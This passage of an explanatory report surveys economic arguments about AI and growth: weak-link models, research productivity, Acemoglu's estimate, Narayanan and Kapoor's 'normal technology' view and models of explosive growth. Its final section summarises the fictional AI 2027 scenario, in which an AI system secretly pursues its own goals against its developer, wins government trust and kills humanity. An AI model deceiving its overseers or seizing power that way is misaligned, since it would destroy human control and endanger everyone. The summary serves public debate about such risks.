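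The model has a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out wholly new products. Jones and Tonetti say adding them would be a useful next step. Jones expects something between acceleration and business as usual. He thinks annual growth might exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, according to *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of his article.

Jones now works for Anthropic, an AI developer. According to a note in the translation, the company approached him after the article had reached proofs, and he would be a paid employee there from 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. Alex Imas, whose argument with Ben Moll is discussed below, has joined Google, as Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports. It is hard to see a commercial motive for their scepticism about growth, since both companies benefit when investors expect more of it.

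### Why more research effort buys less technology

Weak links would matter less if AI researchers kept inventing ways around them. Economists describe research with an *idea production function*:

growth rate of knowledge = θ × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, which in practice usually means total factor productivity.
- *S* is research effort, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for how productive each one is. AI researchers count too.
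- θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- λ shows how far extra effort turns into extra discoveries. If it equals one, doubling the effort doubles the discoveries. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If it were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same rate forever.

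The standard evidence on β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared growth in many fields with the research effort behind it and found that research productivity was falling sharply in every field they studied. For the United States as a whole, it halves every 13 years, according to a passage quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), so American research effort must double every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

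Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and β = 3 from that paper, and these values fit the 13-year figure. Growth stays constant only if *S*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, so with these values technology grows about a third as fast as research effort. If effort doubles every 13 years, it grows 5.5 percent a year and technology grows about 1.8 percent, close to the long-run growth of American income per person.

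Now suppose that AI raises research effort tenfold, once, and that effort then grows as before. The growth rate of technology immediately rises tenfold too. But as technology advances beyond its old path, each further idea is harder to find, so growth slows until it is back at its old rate. This happens when *A*³ is ten times what it would otherwise have been, which makes the level of technology 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as high.

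With these values, technology would grow at 18 percent a year at the moment of the jump, under 6 percent after five years and about 3 percent after 15. By then it would be 1.8 times as high as otherwise, so most of the eventual gain would already have arrived. The bottleneck argument therefore depends on something spreading the effect out. If the same tenfold increase in effort came evenly over 15 years, technology would be about 1.4 times as high as otherwise by the end of that period, an extra 2.4 percent a year. Delays between an invention and its use would spread out the economic effect further.

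The equation may also understate the effect of new ideas, because an idea can let machines take over a new task as well as improve how they do an existing one. When Jones and Tonetti gave their January model a single 25 percent rise in research productivity, output per person after 20 years was 22 percent above the old trend, compared with 4 percent without the rise. The cube-root rule alone would give a final gain of about 8 percent. Their model uses the same λ and β, so the difference comes from what ideas do once they are found.

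Research also has weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that Baumol's cost disease can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas, just as it can when AI automates the production of goods. If AI can do an unlimited amount of half the tasks in research and σ is again 0.5, effective research effort doubles, or quadruples if the scientists move to the remaining tasks. Under the idea production function, a fourfold increase raises technology by a factor of about 1.6.

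Competition could also push research towards smaller discoveries. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose between combining closely related ideas and combining distant ones, which is riskier but more rewarding. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals displace each invention sooner, so inventions are profitable for less time. Under some conditions, firms combine more distant ideas as AI takes over more research tasks, then return to closer ones once it does most of them. This result is theoretical, but Bazzichi and colleagues also cite evidence from a study of scientific papers. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent, so knowledge may grow much less than the number of papers.

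### The speed limit on experiments

Biomedicine offers the most detailed estimate of how far AI can speed up a science. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divided a research project into nine tasks:

1. reviewing what is known
2. forming hypotheses
3. designing experiments
4. getting ethical approval and permits
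5. carrying out experiments
6. analysing data
7. interpreting results
8. writing the paper
9. publishing it

Only the fifth is mainly physical. They defined levels of AI ability up to a "maximum" at which AI does expert work with little or no supervision, searched the literature for reported speedups, and questioned eight senior biomedical researchers.

Their review suggests that the AI of 2025 could roughly double the speed of research. Future systems might speed up cognitive tasks by as much as 100 times and physical tasks by as much as 25 times. The reported cases vary enormously:

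- An AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, a job that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours.
- A robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120.
- A protein-engineering project took six months, compared with the usual 6 to 12. Its developers thought continuous operation might cut that to a week or two.

Some of these figures come from the systems' developers, and a fast result on one task does not mean the whole project finishes sooner. The eight researchers doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments, but found large gains plausible in writing, reviewing and publishing papers. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be a critical bottleneck.

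Hebenstreit and colleagues also point to limits that intelligence cannot remove, including the pace of biological processes. Suppose a project spends 50 percent of its time on cognitive tasks, 30 percent on hands-on laboratory work and 20 percent waiting for cells to grow or animals to age. If the cognitive tasks become 100 times as fast and the laboratory work 25 times as fast, but the waiting takes as long as before, the project takes 0.005 + 0.012 + 0.2 = 0.217 of its former time, so it runs 4.6 times as fast. Even if the cognitive and laboratory work took no time, the project would run only five times as fast.

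There are two ways around this limit. One is to run more projects in parallel. One automated workflow in the review handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times the manual rate. Each experiment still takes as long as the chemistry requires, but researchers as a whole learn faster. The other way is to replace experiments with predictions, as the AI system AlphaFold did for the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately excluded such replacements and estimated only how much AI could speed up existing methods, so their figures are better read as limits on current biomedical research methods than as permanent limits on biology.

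Medical progress could even slow the economy while making people better off. The Korea Times article predicts that AI will help people with chronic diseases live longer while treatments for dementia lag behind. More workers would then go into elderly care, where productivity rises slowly. Conversable Economist suggests that the health gains from AI-based research may matter more to people than its effect on economic growth. If many people gained several more decades of healthy life while GDP figures stayed unremarkable, that would fit the growth-limited version well.

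### The five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas bring these arguments together. They accept that growth theory permits an explosion. A standard textbook model, with values that look harmless, produces one once machines can replace labour, because labour then no longer holds back the return on additional machines. Their objection is that growth above 10 percent within 10 to 15 years requires five things to happen together:

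1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy a lot of economic value.
5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research and development.

The condition on spending restates the weak-link argument. Moll and Imas suggest that spending might shift to messy jobs, goods whose value lies in human relationships, and scarce physical inputs. People can keep doing a job even when a machine could do it. Machines can already pour coffee, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, yet in 2023 a Starbucks barista in Washington earned $17.47 an hour plus tips. As incomes rise, people can afford human service, which keeps labour in the economy.

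The worry that there will be too few buyers looks weaker over a decade or more. The same foundation regards shortfalls in demand as temporary and says governments and central banks can correct them. It also argues, however, that if the owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse.

Moll and Imas go too far in requiring all five conditions. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, rapid automation of existing work and heavy investment are enough for growth of 15 percent. Sustaining double-digit growth may require explosive technology growth, but a few years of double-digit growth seem possible without it. The conditions are also connected, since AI that can automate research could probably automate much other work quickly. Multiplying five separate probabilities would therefore make the outcome look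 less likely than it is.

Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent is a judgment about how the obstacles add up, and they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. The worked example above gives a similar figure, 4.7 percent, when half of all tasks become free over 15 years and workers do not move to other work, but Moll and Imas do not derive theirs that way.

Their bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent through 2033 is easier to check. It tests the most dramatic forecasts, including Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people should plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. It is a poor test of moderate growth, partly because it ends three to eight years before the period their argument covers does. They would win even in the fastest case in Jones's slides, where growth is about 7 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040.

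### Where the argument weakens

The argument is much stronger against 30 percent annual growth than against 10 percent. In the earlier economy of equal tasks, where displaced workers can move to other tasks, AI must make 86 percent of tasks free to add 30 percent a year for 15 years if σ = 0.5, or 94 percent if σ = 0.3. To add 10 percent a year, it must make 51 or 63 percent free. Someone who expects AI and robots to take over two thirds of today's work by 2041 therefore needs more than weak links to argue that growth will stay in single digits.

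The speed of automation matters as much as the final share of tasks automated. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. This need not contradict the weak-link result. With σ = 0.5 and workers moving to the remaining tasks, making 30 percent of tasks free doubles output. That doubling would add less than 5 percent a year if it took 15 years, but nearly 20 percent a year if it took four.

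Bayesian Investor attacks the same part of the argument. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from about a century of automation, in which machines took over roughly 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Bayesian Investor argues that AI broke with that pattern once it could learn across many tasks, and that the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the change. He predicts robots with the general abilities of a typical worker around the end of the decade, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The elasticity between human tasks and machine tasks no longer matters once no essential task needs human labour.

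That last step is correct within the model, but it depends entirely on the robots. The author mainly cites rapid progress on computer-based tasks and claims that the same pattern will extend to physical ones. Even with robots, weak links would remain. Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to persist after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources, which AI cannot create.

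The exchange shows that the growth-limited scenario assumes an unstated limit on what AI can do. AI can keep improving indefinitely at proofs, programs and molecular design, but there must be something else the economy needs that AI cannot do or that people insist on having a human do. Caring for a confused patient at night, an example from Jones and Tonetti, might meet either condition. Rewiring an old building, another of their examples, probably qualifies only until a robot can do it.

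The research half of the argument has a different weakness, which is that research effort may keep growing. A one-time tenfold rise in effort raises technology only 2.15 times, but if effort keeps growing, so does technology, at about a third of the rate. For technology to grow 10 percent a year, effort must grow 33 percent a year (1.1³ = 1.33). For technology to grow 30 percent a year, effort must more than double every year.

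Human scientists have never come close to that, but computing power has. In 冷眸's translation, Jones cites an Epoch AI estimate that the effective computing power used to train AI models grows about tenfold a year, from both more chips and better algorithms. If research effort grew at that pace, technology would more than double every year. The counterargument is that computing power supplies only some of what research needs. When AI has taken over half of all research tasks, another tenfold increase in computing power doesn't help with the other half, so effective effort stops growing.

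The main uncertainty is therefore whether the human share of research will keep shrinking, and how fast. Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that hard-to-improve research steps limit AI's effect on the production of ideas. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can still become explosive despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bazzichi and colleagues review both and note the disagreement. A laboratory where AI designs the experiments but people still carry them out supports Jones's argument, though the evidence would shift towards Davidson's if the number of experiments that need people fell every year.

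## The case that AI is a normal technology

The weak-link models estimate what the economy gains once AI is doing a task. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there when they began this work, focus more on how long it takes to reach that point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did.

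Narayanan and Kapoor think a "normal" technology can still have major effects. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared AI's effect on mental work to the effect of earlier industrial revolutions on mechanical work. He and Kapoor present gradual change as their median expectation and attach no probabilities or growth rates to it. They also think AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so their argument supports the growth-limited version of the moderate scenario.

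### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan divides the path from a new model to a changed economy into methods, applications, early adoption and adaptation, most recently in the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

Methods, meaning the models and techniques themselves, improve fastest, though chips, money and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas limit the pace. For decades, for example, most of the field neglected neural networks, which modern AI is built on. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers.

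Applications are products that people can use, such as a coding assistant built on a language model. Developers can improve them only as quickly as they can learn from mistakes. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect better data, but this took more than two decades because errors on real roads are dangerous. A lot of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each firm. Narayanan also explained to Tim O'Reilly in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?* that customers expect software to behave the same way every time, which language models do not do.

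Early adoption depends on people changing their habits and, where errors can do serious harm, on evidence of safety. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests the tool could partly rely on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, including in criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

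Adaptation, the reorganisation of firms, jobs and laws around a technology, is the slowest stage. At first, factory owners replaced their steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had learned to bring power to each machine, lay out the factory as a production line, and hire and train workers differently. Narayanan thinks this stage has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering. He speculates that cheap code might eventually lead companies to build their own programs for each team instead of buying one product that everybody uses.

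The stages explain why there is a delay, but not how long it must be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe their thesis, that a long causal chain separates capability from impact, as a weak claim, almost a tautology. But the steps in a long chain can still happen quickly. The estimate of "decades" comes from historical comparison, above all with electricity, and depends on which comparison is used. The economist Paul Krugman would give equal weight to the postwar productivity boom, which had no radical new technology behind it, and to the computer-driven boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early. Neither closely fits the pattern of a major invention followed by a large, delayed payoff.

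### Has AI already spread too fast for this?

By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. This seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they reply that the comparison leaves out how much people use the technology and what it costs. A personal computer was expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot, and in 2024 AI was in use for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

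Use has grown since then. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who produced those figures, found that 55 percent of adults used generative AI in August 2025. The share of working hours spent using it had risen rapidly, from 4.1 percent in November 2024 to 5.7 percent, but people still worked about 94 percent of their hours without it.

Heavier use of AI does not guarantee more finished work. Centrum.cz's *AI píše o třetinu víc kódu. Jenže hotového softwaru nepřibývá* reports on a study of hundreds of software firms by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University. After the firms introduced AI agents, the amount of code rose by about 30 percent, but the number of completed tasks and larger features did not change significantly. Colleagues had to check the extra code, and the average review took 49 percent longer. The software industry took up AI early, and this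 is the kind of bottleneck one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's stages.

The wider economy still fit the pattern in the spring of 2026 too. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of the labour market, though he disagrees with them about AI's dangers. GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had looked vulnerable. But these figures are weak evidence, because in Jones and Tonetti's model growth can look ordinary for decades before it explodes.

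*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes a more serious reply, which concerns future AI. It disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that its progress has strict speed limits. Unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory, a capable enough AI could help with its own adoption. It could study how a firm works, write the software that connects it to the firm's systems, explain the changes to staff and review the current backlog of code.

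Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped electricity would be a drop-in replacement, and it did not work. The comparison is weakest here, because the slow part of electrification was working out what to do, and AI may be good at that. It is stronger where delays have other causes. A hospital that knows how to use a new system still has to satisfy its regulator and decide who is liable when the system is wrong.

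### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put a number on slow adoption. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

For the first factor, Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages. He assumed using it would be profitable within the decade for 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. For the second factor, he averaged two studies, one of writing and one of customer support, and got a 27 percent saving in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on each task is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the total to 0.53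 percent, because the studies covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI to learn.

The shakiest input is the 23 percent. It comes from research on computer vision, whose costs differ from those of language models, and it could more than quadruple if AI became cheap enough. Changing the inputs one after another has these effects:

| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
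| Acemoglu's values | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Using AI is profitable for every task it can affect | 2.9% | 0.28 points |
| The savings are also twice as large | 5.7% | 0.56 points |
| AI can also affect twice as many tasks | 11.5% | 1.1 points |

Other economists' estimates are mostly higher than Acemoglu's. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied his framework to different readings of the evidence and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues uses much the same multiplication and gives a gain of about 3 percent by 2030, nearly five times Acemoglu's in much less time. His estimate now looks too low as a forecast of AI's effect on existing work. But even in the bottom row of the table, growth is well within the historical range, so the case for moderate growth does not depend on his particular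 inputs.

Acemoglu's estimate depends much more on what the formula leaves out. He excluded AI's effect on scientific discovery because he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. Under the idea production function described earlier, a tenfold rise in research effort spread over 15 years would add 2.4 percentage points to annual growth, more than 30 times the entire effect he estimated. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make the omission harder to defend, although theorems by themselves add little to output.

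### Could AI slow science?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the missing research term is that large. *Could AI slow science?* (2025) starts from what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially but progress has not kept up. Universities and funders reward scientists for publishing a lot. AI makes papers much easier to write without necessarily making breakthroughs easier, so it could widen the gap.

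AI could also harm science directly. Researchers who lack the expertise to use AI tools properly can publish errors that others then build on, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already identified more than 600 papers affected by faulty use of machine learning. They argue that science rewards truth better than markets do but copes worse with sudden changes in technology. AI can therefore benefit individual scientists without benefiting science as a whole.

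The best evidence for this comes from a study of scientific papers, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published three times as much on a narrower range of topics. Infobae's *Los científicos que usan IA publican mucho más* (2026) reports that the study's team, led by the sociologist James Evans, trained a model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI received 4.8 times as many citations and became research team leaders 1.4 years earlier. But the AI-assisted papers prompted 22 percent less interaction between studies, and citations were concentrated on a few star papers. Evans sees a public-goods problem, because the choice that is best for each scientist narrows the whole field.

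This evidence does not establish that AI slows science. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* notes that the relationships are associations, so ambitious scientists may simply be more likely to take up AI. The narrowing of topics by nearly 5 percent is also small beside the threefold rise in papers. The roughly 311,000 AI-assisted papers make up less than 1 percent of the sample and date from 2024 or earlier, before AI could do much research on its own.

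Mathematics offers a different example from 2026. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the 17-million-line, computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." The result is still new knowledge, and other mathematicians can build on it. Tao's complaint is that it came without the understanding that usually accompanies a proof and helps people find the next one. How much this matters depends on whether people or machines will be looking for the next proof.

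An October 2026 essay, *A golden age of science is coming*, makes the opposite case. Until recently, science could expand only by training more people, and the most able tend to go into research first. The essay cites a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu, who estimate that the expansion of American research lowered the average ability of researchers by 37 to 53 percent, which explains a substantial part of the fall in research productivity. If they are right, the difficulty of finding new ideas may be rising more slowly than the standard figures imply, and adding AI researchers, which can all be copies of the best one, would achieve more than those figures imply. The essay concedes that it is far too early to tell how much AI will raise total factor productivity.

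### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" misleads people who accept all this about present-day AI but still expect a superintelligent system to eliminate the delays. They argue that *power*, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, determines AI's effect on the world. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. They would therefore compare an AI with people who have the help of AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

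"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges exceptions such as chess, where a human paired with a computer can hardly do better than to play whatever the computer suggests. But it predicts that few real-world tasks will resemble chess. It argues that in many other tasks, people already perform close to the limit that chance allows. It therefore predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

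If that is right, people will keep control of AI because it is profitable. A poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. Human supervision would then remain a bottleneck however capable the models become. They also expect human control to prevent a catastrophe, and would rather keep AI out of powerful positions than rely on making its goals perfectly safe. They do not extend the argument about slow adoption to deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adapt.

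The argument fails wherever the human partner stops contributing, and this may happen more often in research than the argument assumes. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who has worked on two famous problems with the company's model Claude, says that Claude left him behind in the final stage, The New Indian Express reports. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI, however. It is much closer to chess than to running a hospital, because a computer can check each step immediately and a wrong attempt harms nobody.

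### Where the two sides agree and where they would part

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides regard AI as a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they write, automating one part of research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if someone built and deployed it within the next decade.

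| | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Not soon, because building it requires slow feedback from the real world | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, as of late 2025 |
| Near-perfect benchmark scores | Show little about whether AI can replace workers | Some are important evidence that AI research is close to automation |
| Reliability at everyday errands | Likely to take much longer than ten years | Plausible within five years, probable within ten |
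| AI that automates AI research | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, still hold | Capabilities improve very rapidly |

Several outcomes that people treat as evidence for either the normal-technology view or *AI 2027* don't favor one over the other. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs, so a few more years of ordinary growth would not refute the *AI 2027* side.

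Both sides also predicted that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. Results from 2026 have already proved this wrong, at least in mathematics. Since both sides made the mistake, it does not show which of them is right about the economy, but it does suggest that both underestimated how soon AI would contribute to research.

A more useful test is whether AI can take on unfamiliar work without a long adjustment period. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In May 2026, he and his colleagues accepted that agents could work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. Such agents are still less general than an assistant that can handle whatever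 its owner needs, and he has not changed his mind.

Evidence of AI improving itself would divide the two sides most sharply, and Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about it. In April 2025 they argued that the outside world would slow AI's effects even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast. In the joint essay they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break of that kind, though he still did not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

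## The case that automated research leads to explosive growth or catastrophe

Both arguments for modest growth rely on something staying scarce: human work in the weak-link models, and organisations' ability to change in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The opposing argument is that AI good enough to do research would ease those scarcities by designing better AI, better robots and easier ways to install both. A period of modest effects would then be only a stage on the way to much larger ones.

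History offers some support for the prediction of explosive growth. World economic growth sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, which Davidson explains with a feedback loop: more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. The loop stopped in the late nineteenth century, when extra output no longer led to larger populations. It would start again if output could buy AI workers.

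### When output buys workers

Suppose that machines can do all the work of producing goods. The economy saves part of its output and spends it on machines and on computers that run AI workers. These produce more output, which pays for more of them, and nobody has to wait for a child to grow up. In the simplest model in Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the stock of machines then grows at

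growth rate = *s* × *p* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves, *p* is what a machine produces in a year as a multiple of its own cost, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out. If a machine produces its own cost in a year, the economy saves 40 percent and a tenth of the machines wear out, growth is 30 percent a year. With *p* fixed, growth stays at that rate. It accelerates if technology keeps raising *p*.

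Whether growth becomes explosive therefore depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the computing hardware and electricity for one worker cost less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output the economy saves. They put the cost at $15,000, based on the chip prices of the time and a standard estimate of the human brain's computing power. At that cost, the economy would have to save about 20 percent of its output to grow that fast, which is ordinary for a rich country. But if matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power, which is also plausible, the economy would have to save everything it produced. Chip prices had been halving about every two and a half years, so an error of that size would delay explosive growth by about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies,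 which could matter more.

Land and raw materials are harder to multiply, but they earn less than 5 percent of income. If their share stayed at 5 percent, output could grow 20 times as fast as technology, compared with 1.5 times today. Technology growth of 1 percent a year would support output growth of 20 percent. If the economy could not find substitutes for scarce materials, their share would rise and growth would eventually slow.

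### When AI does the research

Automating research alone has a weaker effect. In the idea production function described earlier, the growth rate of technology is proportional to *S*^λ × *A*^(−β). If machines do the research, society can buy more research effort (*S*) as output rises, so *S* rises in proportion to the level of technology (*A*). The growth rate of technology is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). It accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which means the extra research that each advance makes possible must more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next idea.

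The standard estimate of λ/β for the whole economy is about one third, so the condition fails by a wide margin. Automated research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from one third to one half of the population growth rate. On its own, this result supports the moderate scenario.

Trammell and Korinek give two reasons why automated research might still lead to explosive growth. First, research effort could jump in the short run. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that capacity has been doubling every ten months. Second, these virtual researchers could work on machines that replace people in production. The surge might fade if people still had to make everything, but it could bring forward the date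 when machines replace them.

With both loops running, the condition is much easier to meet. Let output be proportional to *A* × *K*^α, where *K* stands for everything that savings can buy and α measures how much output depends on it. Growth accelerates if

α + λ/β > 1

Trammell and Korinek, and Erdil and Besiroglu, arrive at this condition in different notation. While people still do most of the work in production, α is about one third, the sum is about two thirds and growth does not accelerate. If machines do all the work and land's share is 5 percent, α is 0.95, the sum is about 1.28 and growth accelerates. On this view, the moderate scenario is unstable because automated research pushes the economy from the first case towards the second.

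Economists have also proposed limits that the condition leaves out. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, however many researchers there are. Firms may invest less in an invention if a rival's AI will soon make it obsolete. Research may also need information that only real economic activity generates, in which case millions of virtual scientists would still have to wait for the rest of the economy.

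### Could the loop run on software alone?

The ratio λ/β varies by field. Trammell and Korinek report estimates of about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, the two fields that determine how many AI researchers the world can run. An explosion could therefore start in AI research even though the ratio is too low for one in the economy as a whole.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when this would happen with no additional chips or human researchers. He separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and *capability* is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Each has to improve fast enough:

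- efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort
- capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Both returns must exceed one. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in any weak-link model. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks, and the amount of AI labour does not grow.

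Efficiency has been growing at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year and research effort at 0.86, so efficiency returns are 1.07, barely enough. Capability returns are about 3.5. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. His firmer finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns were lower than capability's in 80 percent of the runs.

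The capability estimate may be too high. It is based on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and on the assumption that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work people still do. At the recent pace of doubling, the share done by people would shrink by more than 90 percent a year, which seems very fast for work that includes deciding what to study.

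Tadepalli's larger omission is the computing power that experiments need, which Tadepalli names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes this its main argument against a fast explosion. Chips that run an AI researcher cannot run experiments at the same time, so a company that is short of chips should run no copies of the AI if its ideas are only as good as those of the best human researchers. The article forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. That is fast by historical standards but not explosive.

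### The story told in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Alexander published in April 2025, is a story about the software loop. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. The story expresses the speedup as a multiplier, where 10 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as it would in ten months without AI.

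| Date in the story | Multiplier | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Solve well-specified coding problems |
| January 2027 | 3 | Run experiments almost as well as top human experts |
| March 2027 | 4 | Write code better than any human |
| June 2027 | 10 | Do most of the research, with people adding little |
| August 2027 | 25 | Dominate AI research |
| September 2027 | 50 | Outdo every human at AI research |

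These numbers already allow for bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet research on algorithms goes only four times as fast. Algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power. A fourfold speed-up in algorithms therefore roughly doubles the overall pace, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes to the scenario.

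By September the newest system, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is secretly working against the company. Researchers find signs of this, someone leaks their memo to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the system. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI's successors gain the government's trust, help it build a robot economy, and then kill everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside oversight and builds a safer system, which leaves a very small group of humans in control. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox summarise the outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

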